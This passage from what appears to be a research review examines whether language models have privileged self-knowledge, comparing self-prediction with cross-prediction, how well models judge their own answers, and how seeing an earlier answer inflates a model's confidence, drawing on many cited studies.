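A model can predict itself better than another model predicts it without having privileged access. For example, model A predicts itself 10 percentage points better than model B predicts it, but A also predicts B better than B predicts itself. A is the better predictor, and its behaviour is easier to predict. Averaged over both models, self-prediction and cross-prediction are equally accurate, at 70%. Binder and colleagues found that each model predicted itself better than the other model did. A difference in general ability can't explain that result, though similarity between the predictor and its target still might.

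Negative results are harder to interpret than positive ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, states the hypothesis as a claim about what a model can do "under appropriate elicitation". A failed test may therefore mean either that the model lacks the information or that the researchers asked for it in the wrong way.

### Knowledge of AI assistants in general

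A simple way to check whether a prediction is about the model itself is to ask the same question about AI in general. Blandfort and Pawar did this in their nine evaluations of behaviour. The table shows how closely different predictions followed a model's measured rates. In the first three rows, the models saw the exact questions from the evaluation.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
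|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, each asked about itself, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

The first two rows differ by less than the margin of error, so omitting the model from the question had no detectable effect. The last two rows have an unfair advantage, because averaging over several models cancels out some of the random error in each. A fairer test is to compare each model's answers about itself with its own behaviour, and then with the behaviour of each other model. The correlations were 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with that of the others. The gap would have been much larger if the answers had described the particular model that gave them.

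Models also showed no special self-knowledge when given records of their own past behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, predicted a model's behaviour from the same records better than the model itself did, with an average correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.19.

How much these results mean depends on how much of a model's behaviour is specific to that model. Blandfort and Pawar estimated this as a share of the reliable variation in behaviour. For accuracy on academic subjects, the share was only about 4%, because models mostly do badly on the same subjects, so even excellent self-knowledge would have given a model little advantage. The share was as high as 97% for some tests of agents, but in those tests the models had to predict the outcome of a long interaction from the starting situation alone.

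On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted lower rates when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. The difference was 15 percentage points when they had only a description of the situation and 9 points when they had the exact questions. Since the models' predictions about themselves were too low on average, asking about AI agents in general removed much of the bias.

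The strongest objection to this study is that a model never has to compute such rates, so it might have information about its next reply but none about the rates. The study also found that when models were given the exact questions, their predictions about themselves added a little information to what other models' behaviour already showed, with a partial correlation of 0.12. Part of this could come from reading the questions well rather than from self-knowledge.

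### Similar models

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested whether a model's answers fit its own probabilities better than they fit the probabilities of a very similar model. They used 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, none specially trained for the task.

They measured each model's preference between two sentences, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", in two ways. The direct measure uses the probabilities the model assigns to the sentences:

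direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

For the prompted measure, the researchers asked each model which sentence was better English, or whether each sentence was acceptable, and compared the probabilities of its possible answers. They then correlated each model's prompted preferences with its own direct preferences and with those of every other model. The most similar models were versions of the same model trained from different random starting points. If models have privileged access to their own probabilities, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of another version.

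On the 294 sentence pairs where the models disagreed, the correlation within a single model never exceeded 0.25. It was not significantly higher than the correlation between a model and its relatives, and was only about 0.03 higher than the correlation between unrelated models. The results were similar when models chose between two possible next words. Some of those tests used nonsense sentences and random strings of words, which have no correct answer that could make all models agree.

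Song and colleagues conclude that how well one model's answers fit another's probabilities depends on how similar the two models are, with no extra advantage when they are the same model. This could also explain Binder and colleagues' results. When Llama 70B and GPT-4o are trained to predict Llama's replies, Llama, unlike GPT-4o, starts with the same habits as the model it has to predict. A model very similar to Llama might have done just as well, but Binder and colleagues did not test one.

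However, the statistical control for similarity would miss perfect self-knowledge. If every model's answers matched its own probabilities perfectly, model A's answers would fit model B's probabilities exactly as well as A's own probabilities fit B's. Similarity would then account for every correlation, leaving no extra advantage for the model itself. The low correlations within each model are better evidence against self-knowledge, because they would be 1 if self-knowledge were perfect.

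Training makes models much better at describing themselves, but here too a closely related model can describe a model as well as it describes itself. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe features of Llama 3.1 8B. A feature is a pattern in the model's activations that responds to a certain kind of text, such as the names of cities. Another model graded how closely each description matched a reference description.

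| Model trained to describe Llama 3.1 8B's features | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, its predecessor | 77.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, its post-trained version | 77.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 |

Li and colleagues interpret this as privileged access, because the model and its variants beat a much larger model and one from another company. But the predecessor did as well as the model itself on this measure and three others. The results also depended on how well the models' activations were aligned. After the researchers trained a translation from Llama 3.1 8B's activations to the 70B model's, the larger model's score rose to 74.1.

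Whether this counts as self-knowledge depends partly on the definition. If a near-twin can describe a model just as well as the model can, the model has no information unique to it. But an auditor may not have a near-twin, and the model's own report could still be the best one available.

### Outsiders with the same training data

Li and colleagues found a much larger advantage on another task. They gave Qwen3 8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", and trained it to predict whether and how its answer would change without the hint. It was completely right 83.4% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data about Qwen, was right only 58.1% of the time. Without training, Qwen was right 8.9% of the time and rarely predicted that the hint made any difference.

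*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar contest between Qwen3 8B and the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, using behaviours from realistic conversations instead of planted hints. In one example, Gemma 3 27B explained a line of code, `randomNum(10, 2)`, which returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 replies, apparently because the code called its two inputs "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30.

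An AI agent found thousands of such behaviours and tested which edits to the prompt changed them. The researchers turned the results into yes-or-no questions. The correct answer was "yes" if an edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if the change was at most 15 points. They trained both models on the same 23,944 questions about one of them, then repeated this with questions about the other. On about 1,400 to 1,500 new questions about each model, the outsider did as well as the model itself.

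Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on either model and saw only the conversation and the proposed edit, also did about as well as the trained models or better. Most of the information the trained models could use was therefore probably in the text.

Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs from that of Li and colleagues. Privileged access may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues also found no advantage when models predicted whether hints or a user's follow-up questions would sway them. Alternatively, a model may have to learn its general habits from the training data before it can use any inside information. Planted hints are all alike, so a model can learn those habits quickly. With a much wider range of behaviours, both models may still have been learning the habits when training ended. This is the strongest objection to the negative result, and training on more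 data could test it.

### Clues in the text

An outsider doesn't have to be a language model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* re-examines an experiment that seemed to show that models can read their own activations. In that experiment, researchers sorted sentences into two groups by the activations they produced in Llama 3.1 8B. They then showed Llama some sentences with their groups and asked it to sort new ones. Its accuracy was well above chance.

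The re-examination compared Llama with a linear classifier that was given only the input embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the model processes it. The classifier matched or beat Llama, so the task didn't require access to activations. In a second version of the experiment, the groups depended on whether a sentence described something unethical. When the researchers shuffled the labels so that the groups no longer followed the sentences' meaning, Llama did hardly better than it would have by always naming the larger group.

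The same comparison undermined a test of whether models can report how strongly they favour their own knowledge over a false statement in the prompt. Gemma 3 27B chose among three levels and was right 48% of the time for its own knowledge and 42% for the false statement. A linear classifier that saw only two names from the question, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 57% and 50% of the time. The classifier's lead over Llama 3 70B was smaller.

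These comparisons show that a model could solve the tasks from the text alone, but they don't show that it did. The test with shuffled labels has a different limit, because the model must report an arbitrary pattern in its activations that it may not use in normal processing.

Text can also mislead a model about itself. Song, Lederman and colleagues had four GPT and Gemini models write a sentence at temperatures from 0 to 2 and then say whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after being asked for a crazy sentence and "low" after being asked for a factual one, whatever the real temperature. In a second test, each model also judged sentences by the other models, and the models did no better on their own temperature than on that of others.

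However, no model did better than chance in this second test, so the test could hardly have revealed an advantage. Temperature is also an unusual target because the software applies it after the model has computed its probabilities, so the model can only infer it from the tokens it has written. In principle, the model could do this better than an outsider, because a low temperature makes its tokens less surprising than its entropy implies and an outsider doesn't know its exact probabilities, but a single sentence contains few tokens to judge by.

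In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The prompt was the same with and without the injection, so an outsider could not have told from reading it whether a concept had been injected. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

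*Can LLMs Introspect?* acknowledges that this experiment meets the requirement of privileged access by design, but the models may only have noticed that something was unusual. To test this, the paper adds trials in which nothing is injected, but the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injection in these trials too. Even when they could answer that the prompt had been manipulated, they could not reliably tell manipulated prompts from injections. The researchers could not test the Claude models this way because they lacked the necessary access to the models' activations.

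### Explanations that help others predict a model

A model could also show self-knowledge by explaining its decisions in a way that helps others predict it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained their answers. Five other models then predicted, first without the explanation and then with it, what each model would answer for a similar case, such as a patient of a different age. The test used 7,000 such pairs of cases.

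The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations achieved:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. The models' explanations of their own answers had gains of 11% to 37%.

However, a plausible explanation from any source might help. For the three strongest models in each family, the researchers therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

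| Model family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from outsiders' explanations | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

(Some differences don't match the columns exactly because of rounding.)

Models' own explanations were better than outsiders' in every family, and the differences are statistically reliable but small. Outsiders' explanations provided about 90% of the benefit that models' own explanations did. If predictors are right 70% of the time without an explanation, a 3-point difference in normalised gain equals only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy.

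Some of the advantage may come from reasoning that the model wrote before answering, which an outsider doesn't see. That can't explain all of it, because the Gemma models don't write such reasoning and still had an advantage, though the smallest one.

A more serious problem is that the outside models all came from other families, so the comparison left out the most similar models, which were the most likely to do as well. The outside models also explained their own reasons for giving the answer, not the other model's. Two doctors who reach the same diagnosis may weigh the symptoms differently, and each doctor's explanation will then fit their own next diagnosis better. The result shows that models' explanations reflect how they make decisions, but it doesn't show that a very similar model's explanation would be worse.

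Even a model's own explanations can mislead. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of these explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not taking action. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

### Untrained models predicting each other

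Naphade and colleagues compared self-prediction and cross-prediction on four tasks, without any training. In the first three, models predicted words in their replies, predicted their choices in ethical dilemmas, and identified which of several similar prompts had produced a text. In the fourth, a model wrote ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model had to guess the word. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

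The researchers chose tasks on which different models give very different answers, so that a model could not succeed by giving an answer common to all of them. But this choice also makes the similarity between the predicting model and its target matter more. If Llama's answer to a creative writing prompt is unlike any other model's, another model that bases its prediction on its own answer will predict Llama badly, while Llama can use the same method and be right. The study did not include nearly identical models, which could have separated this effect from self-knowledge, and the outsiders received no data about the models they had to predict. The clue task adds little evidence, because almost all the models scored above 90%.

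### Whether the tasks explain the disagreement

The studies differ in what the model has to predict or report, in who the outsider is and in what the researchers measure:

| Study | What the model predicts or reports | Outsider | Measure | Advantage for the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A simple property of its reply | Another family, same training data | Accuracy and calibration | Yes |
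| Li and colleagues, hints | Its answer without a hint | Another family, same training data | Accuracy | Yes |
| Li and colleagues, features | What a feature responds to | Its predecessor, same training data | Match with a reference description | No |
| Mayne and colleagues | Reasons for its answer | Other families | Accuracy of other models' predictions | Small |
| Naphade and colleagues | Words, choices, prompts and clues | Other models, untrained | Mostly accuracy | Yes |
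| Song and colleagues, language | Its preference between sentences or words | Near-twins and others, untrained | Correlation | No |
| Song, Lederman and colleagues, temperature | Its sampling temperature | Other models, untrained | Accuracy | No |
| Karvonen and colleagues | The effect of editing a prompt | Another family, same training data | Accuracy and AUROC | No |
| Blandfort and Pawar | How often it behaves in some way | Other models, untrained | Correlation and average bias | Almost none |

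The results disagree partly because the tasks differ. Models have the clearest advantage in predicting themselves when they can find the outcome by doing the task. Qwen can predict its answer without a hint by answering the question, making any mistake it would normally make, while Llama has to learn which mistakes Qwen makes. A model has no such shortcut for predicting how often a mistake would appear across many long replies to an edited prompt, or how often it would give in to pressure.

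The choice of task can't explain all the differences between these results. Binder and colleagues found no advantage for predictions about hints, while Li and colleagues found a large one. Song and colleagues found no advantage for predictions about next words, which should be among the easiest things for a model to compute, but their models weren't trained to predict their own behavior.

The choice of outsider fits the results at least as well. Every clear advantage comes from a comparison with models from other families or with a mixed group of models. In the feature test, the only one where a closely related model was trained on the same data, the advantage disappeared. The evidence therefore favours similarity over information that only the model itself has, but one test on features does not settle this for predictions of behaviour. A direct test would be to train a model nearly identical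 to Llama on Llama's replies and compare the two models' predictions.

Most of these results don't show how well calibrated a model is, since a model can predict itself more accurately than an outsider does and still be less well calibrated. Blandfort and Pawar's average bias compares predicted rates with actual ones, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Mayne and colleagues found in initial experiments that explanations tended to be more useful when the model stated higher confidence, but this finding doesn't show whether that confidence was justified.

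Naphade and colleagues do compare probabilities in their test of GPT-5.2's choices in ethical dilemmas, but without an outsider to compare against. Binder and colleagues' comparison of Llama with GPT-4o is therefore the only direct evidence here that a model's forecasts of its own behaviour are better calibrated than an outsider's, but those two models are very different.

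## Judging whether an answer is correct when the answer is one's own

A model's own answers may be the hardest for it to judge. If a model mistakes Sydney for the capital of Australia, it will often answer "Sydney", and the same mistake will lead it to say yes when a user asks whether that answer is correct. Another author's wrong answer is more likely to conflict with something the model has learned correctly.

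A model's own wrong answers are also harder for it to reject than many of the wrong options on a multiple-choice test, because sampling tends to produce answers to which the model gives a fairly high probability. The person who writes the test doesn't know which options a particular model will consider likely, so some, such as "Auckland" for the capital of New Zealand, will be easy for it to reject.

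### How a shared error misleads the judge

Suppose model A answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. It gets 30 wrong because of misconceptions, such as the one about Sydney, and 10 because it has to guess. When it judges its answers, it gives each of the 60 right answers and 30 misconceptions a 90% chance of being correct, and each of the 10 guesses a 20% chance.

Model B also gets 60 of the questions right, has 30 misconceptions and guesses on the same 10 questions, but it shares only 10 of A's misconceptions. It gives A's answers a 90% chance of being correct when it agrees with them and 20% when it doesn't. It therefore underrates 20 of A's correct answers because they conflict with its own misconceptions.

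| | A judges its own answers | B judges A's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given 90% | 90, of which 67% are correct | 50, of which 80% are correct |
| Answers given 20% | 10, of which none are correct | 50, of which 40% are correct |
| Wrong answers given 90% | 30 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| ECE | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| AUROC | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Model B knows no more than model A, and it judges A's answers better only because it makes different errors. If B shared all 30 of A's misconceptions, it would judge those answers exactly as badly as A does.

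### Human-written options and a model's own samples

Kadavath and colleagues made the first direct comparison in 2022, using base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They turned multiple-choice questions into true-or-false questions by proposing either the right answer or a random wrong option. P(True), the probability a model assigns to the proposed answer being true, was well calibrated for the largest model on these human-written options, except near 0% and 100%, where the model was overconfident.

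The researchers then asked the models about their own samples on trivia, arithmetic, school maths problems, short programs and passages with a missing word. With only a fixed, general prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%, although the largest model still tended to give correct answers a higher probability than wrong ones. Adding 20 solved examples from the same task made the probabilities reasonably well calibrated. The examples improved calibration much more than AUROC, which suggests they mainly helped the model judge how often its answers to such questions are right.

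Showing the model several of its own samples also improved its judgements on all the tasks with short answers, but helped less with programs and written-out maths solutions. In one example, the question is who was the third president of the United States, and the prompt lists five "brainstormed ideas": James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington. The model then has to judge "James Monroe", which appears once in the list, while Jefferson, the right answer, appears twice.

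Kadavath and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's own samples were harder for it to judge. The samples may lie close to the boundary between what the model considers right and wrong, or the model may be overconfident about them. But the comparison with human-written options doesn't isolate the effect of authorship, because the two sets of answers came from different questions and had different proportions of correct answers. Exactly half of the human-written answers were correct, while the share of correct samples varied widely between tasks.

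### Weaker models' answers are easier to judge

In a second experiment, Kadavath and colleagues kept the questions the same and had models of each size judge samples from models of every size. They measured how well P(True) separated correct answers from wrong ones. Smaller models' samples were easier to classify for judges of every size. The smallest model's own answers were therefore the easiest for it to judge, so the ability of the model that wrote the answers mattered more here than whether it was also the judge. Larger models were better judges, including of their own samples.

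In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 newer models judge each other's answers to problems from 12 benchmarks. As with older models, judges rejected wrong answers less often when a stronger model had written them. A strong model could therefore look bad at judging its own answers even if it made no difference that the answers were its own.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own and each other's solutions to difficult maths problems step by step. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the most errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also missed the most in Gemini's. All three models, including Claude Sonnet 4, spotted errors most easily in solutions by Claude, the weakest of the three, though Claude marked nearly every step as correct.

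### Own errors compared with equally convincing ones

To isolate the effect of authorship, researchers have to control for how convincing each model's errors are to other judges. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this with six open vision-language models, which process images as well as text. Each model judged its own and the other five models' wrong answers to questions about medical images, in a new conversation and without being told who had written them.

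All six models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those written by others. After adjustment for judges that accept most answers and errors that convince most judges, the odds that a judge would accept a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high, depending on the judge, if it had written the answer itself. A judge that accepts 50% of comparable wrong answers by others would accept about 70% of its own at the lowest ratio and 90% at the highest.

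When the models answered the question again without seeing the wrong answer, they gave the same answer, or one compatible with it, 79.0% of the time, so they were not just agreeing with whatever was in the prompt. A narrower check worked better than only hiding the answer. The model first identified a visual detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, then looked for that detail in the image with both answers hidden. This overturned 23.9% of the wrong answers the models had accepted, but also 12.1% of the correct ones.

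The six models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers on average, but this rate is probably unusually high because the questions were medical. In a comparison of five models, the rate was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical questions than on general ones. The six models were also fairly small, with about 4 to 8 billion parameters each.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found a similar bias in text, using 37 models and nine benchmarks. They measured how much a judge would help if a system kept only the answers it accepted:

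verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

In the invented example, if a judge accepts the answers it rates 90% likely to be correct, the gain is 7 percentage points when A judges itself and 20 points when B judges A. In the experiments, the gain was smallest when models judged their own answers, somewhat larger when they judged answers from other models in the same family, and largest when they judged answers from other families. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one model accepted the other's wrong answers. Models that solved more problems also accepted more of their own wrong answers.

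Unlike Jin and colleagues' analysis, these averages don't separate authorship from ability, because a strong model's own errors are also hard for others to spot. Some models may also gain little from a second check, because errors that survive their first check are likely to survive another. Phrases such as "let me check", which suggest that a model checked its work while solving the problem, appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

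Lu and colleagues found larger gains on mathematics and logic puzzles than on factual questions. A judge can check a completed Sudoku without being able to solve the puzzle, but checking an answer about a country's capital takes the same knowledge as giving one.

### Self-evaluation in recent models

Accepting or rejecting an answer doesn't show how confident a model is. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, measured confidence in five open post-trained models by asking each one whether its answer was correct and dividing the probability it gave "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The table shows the results on trivia questions. The last column is the expected calibration error (ECE) a model would have if it were 100% confident in every answer.

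| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | ECE if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3 30B | 73% | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 53% | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| GLM-4 9B | 61% | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

The models could tell their correct answers from their wrong ones fairly well, but they were badly calibrated. Their confidence tended to be near either 0% or 100%. Xie and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning, which keeps shifting probability towards whatever earns slightly more reward. Kadavath and colleagues had found similar miscalibration in an early assistant trained with reinforcement learning. Raising its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed its calibration on three sets of multiple-choice questions.

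Further training can also repair calibration. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B to imitate correct answers and correct judgements of its own answers. Averaged over seven tasks, its ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034 and its AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879. Four of the seven were classification tasks with no self-evaluation. Reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation on the same tasks made the model's confidence less reliable.

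### Predicting whether a model knows the answer

A judge that sees only the question can't be misled by a plausible answer. Kadavath and colleagues defined P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", as the probability that a model will answer a given question correctly. To train a model to predict P(IK), they sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions. If 20 of the 30 were correct, the best prediction for that question was 67%.

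The trained models were well calibrated on new trivia questions but mostly underconfident on other tasks. Their predictions also changed with the information in the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model estimated an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. The estimate rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer.

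A model trained on its own record of right and wrong answers may only have learned which questions are hard for everyone. To test this, researchers took two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same design but different training text, and trained each on its own record. They then looked at questions that only one of the two had answered correctly.

| | 650 questions only A got right | 826 questions only B got right |
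|---|---|---|
| A's average P(IK) | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| B's average P(IK) | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model rated its chance of answering correctly 5 to 7 percentage points higher on the questions it could answer. But each had trained only on its own record, which could explain the difference, so the researchers also trained both models on each record.

| Predictor | AUROC for A's answers | AUROC for B's answers |
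|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| Model B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

Model B was better than model A at predicting whether B's answers were correct, but the two were equally good at predicting whether A's were. Averaged over the two models, the AUROC was 0.868 when a model predicted its own correctness and 0.855 when it predicted the other's. This advantage is small and comes from a single pair of models.

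### Llama and Qwen predicting each other's correctness

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with two larger post-trained models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Both answered exam questions from many academic subjects. The researchers trained both models on about 10,000 of each model's results, then had them predict whether new answers would be correct. The predictor received only the question in one version and both the question and the answer in the other.

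| Predictor | Llama's answers, hidden | Llama's answers, shown | Qwen's answers, hidden | Qwen's answers, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 77.6% | 80.7% | 82.8% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78.2% | 84.4% | 83.1% | 84.6% |

The figures are the share of predictions that were right. When the answers were hidden, the two models did about equally well. When the answers were shown, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it gets 83.5% of the exam questions right and Llama gets 78.3%. A model that can answer a question correctly can compare its answer with the one it is shown. The effect was much larger within the Gemma 3 family, where the 4B model judged its own answers correctly 68.7% of the time and the 27B model judged the same answers correctly 83.1%.

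Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little special knowledge of their own correctness. However, the accuracies with hidden answers are a weak test, because a predictor could score about 78% for Llama and 84% for Qwen by always predicting that the answer is correct. AUROC is more informative, since making the same prediction every time doesn't raise it. The next table averages the AUROC over both models in each pair, so differences in the models' general ability largely cancel out.

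| Pair of models | Hidden: self | Hidden: other | Shown: self | Shown: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues' A and B | 0.868 | 0.855 | – | – |
| Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B | 0.755 | 0.743 | 0.813 | 0.830 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B | 0.729 | 0.720 | 0.783 | 0.797 |
| Qwen3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B | 0.738 | 0.733 | – | – |

On this measure, the two papers' results agree more than their conclusions do. When the answers were hidden, models were slightly better at predicting their own correctness in all four pairs. They were slightly worse at judging their own answers in both pairs where the answers were shown. We would expect this if a model has some idea of which questions it can answer but makes the same errors when judging its answers as it did when writing them.

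The differences are small, though, and with about 3,500 test questions, chance can easily change one of Xiao and colleagues' AUROCs by 0.01. The advantage with hidden answers also doesn't establish privileged access, because a very similar model might predict just as well.

Training could also have hidden an advantage in judging one's own answers, so Xiao and colleagues had five smaller models judge their own and each other's answers without training. The average AUROC was 0.685 for a model's own answers and 0.694 for others'. Qwen3 8B was the best judge of every model's answers, including its own, but its AUROC was lowest on its own. Mistral 7B was the weakest judge overall, and its AUROC was highest on its own answers.

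### Training on many models' records

If models have little special knowledge of their own correctness, one predictor can judge the answers of many models. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on the records of eight models at once, with each model's name in the prompt. They compared it with predictors trained only on the records of the model being judged, and with an untrained model's P(True).

| Predictor | Llama 3.1 8B's answers: ECE | AUROC | Gemma 3 27B's answers: ECE | AUROC |
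|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained P(True) | 0.219 | 0.807 | 0.197 | 0.707 |
| Trained on that model's record | 0.017 | 0.857 | 0.037 | 0.811 |
| Trained on eight models' records | 0.023 | 0.890 | 0.029 | 0.865 |

Nearly all of the fall in ECE comes from training on records of any kind, because a trained model learns how often answers of each kind turn out to be right. Adding the other models' records mainly improves discrimination. Across all eight models, the shared predictor had an average ECE of 0.024, compared with 0.026 for the separate predictors, but its AUROC was 0.041 higher.

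The shared predictor also worked for a model whose record was not in its training data. Its ECE on Qwen3 32B's answers was 0.029, compared with 0.074 for that model's own P(True). It was less well calibrated on a new kind of question, with its ECE rising to 0.105 when the researchers moved it from exam questions to trivia. Adjusting its probabilities using 5% of the trivia results reduced the ECE to 0.031.

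In a version of the predictor that used only the question and the chosen option, leaving out the model's name lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3% but didn't change the expected calibration error. Much of what the predictor learns therefore applies to models in general.

### When the spread of a model's answers tracks correctness

Another measure of a model's confidence is the share of its sampled answers that have the same meaning as its most common answer, even if the wording differs. Nakkiran and colleagues call a model semantically calibrated if these shares match how often the most common answer is correct.

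They expect it because training finds easy ways to lower the log loss, such as naming Paris less often if the model is overconfident in answers of that kind. But the model writes one token at a time, so it has to start adjusting at the first token, which may be "It's" or "The", to name Paris less often. It can do that easily only if it can predict, before it starts to write, how likely it is to name Paris.

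The researchers tested the theory in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models answered trivia and maths questions in a few words, in a full sentence or after writing out their reasoning.

Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly all cases. Size and accuracy made no noticeable difference, so even a small model that was often wrong could have the right spread of answers. Post-trained models were often overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the model trained only to imitate example replies stayed fairly well calibrated, but the version with additional preference training did not.

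Reasoning before answering made base models underconfident on maths questions. On school maths problems, the most common answer among a model's samples was almost always right, but it often made up much less than 100% of them. A model is badly calibrated if its most common answers make up 70% of samples but are right 98% of the time, though a user who takes the most common answer will rarely go wrong. This fits the theory, since a model usually can't predict its answer to a hard problem before reasoning.

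Nakkiran and colleagues also compared five sizes of Qwen2.5 across the three ways of answering. They found that the best-calibrated models were the ones whose answers a small add-on could most easily predict from the question alone.

Kadavath and colleagues' models judged more accurately whether an answer was correct after seeing five of their own sampled answers. This may be because the samples showed roughly how much the models' answers varied, which a single answer can't show. Anyone else who can run the model can measure the same variation, so it isn't information that only the model has.

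The spread of a model's answers can mislead when a question has many correct answers. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models solved harder programming problems but also wrote a wider variety of correct programs, so varied answers no longer meant that the model was unsure.

A narrow spread of sampled answers can also be misleading, because a base model may give the same wrong answer in almost every sample if a misconception is common in its training text. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues' largest models were well calibrated on those questions, but only in a multiple-choice format, where the prompt listed the correct answer among the options.

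## How seeing its own earlier answer changes a model's confidence

When a user asks a model how sure it is of an answer, the answer is usually still in the conversation. Models tend to be more confident when they can see that answer, even if they have received no new information since giving it. One explanation is that models learn from text by other authors, and so treat their own output as evidence about the world.

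### News from an outside author

In training, a model predicts text that people wrote, which often contains facts the model hasn't learned. If an article names the winner of a local election, its author probably checked, so treating the name as correct helps the model predict the rest of the article. Training therefore rewards the model for using earlier text as a source of facts. When the model writes an article itself, the name may be a guess. The guess adds no information about who won, but the model receives the same input as if a well-informed author had written the name.

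Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a well-calibrated model is 60% sure of A. It then reads "A" from a source that is right 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, its confidence in A should rise to

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.93

If a model is 60% confident that the answer is "A", then samples "A" from its own probabilities and reads it, its confidence should stay at 60%, because it was just as likely to write "A" whether or not A is right.

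| What the model reads | Chance of this if A is right | Chance of this if B is right | Correct confidence in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A" from the source | 90% | 10% | 93% |
| "A" from its own sample | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A model that treats its own samples like the source's statements becomes badly overconfident. Suppose it writes "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40% of the time, matching the probability that each is correct. If it is 93% sure of A after writing "A" and 86% sure of B after writing "B", its confidence in its answers averages 90%, but only 52% of them are correct (0.6² + 0.4²).

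Averages can hide this error. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tests models for the martingale property, which holds for Bayesian forecasters: filling in missing observations with samples from their own predictions leaves those predictions unchanged on average. Suppose the model above writes "A" 58% of the time, the same rate it would predict for the source. Its later confidence in A is 93% after "A" and 14% after "B", which averages to its original 60%, so it passes the test. But its average confidence in its answers is 90%, and only about half of them are right.

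The model's next-token predictions on its own samples stay calibrated throughout. Only its confidence about the facts is wrong.

### Why a model shouldn't learn from its own choices

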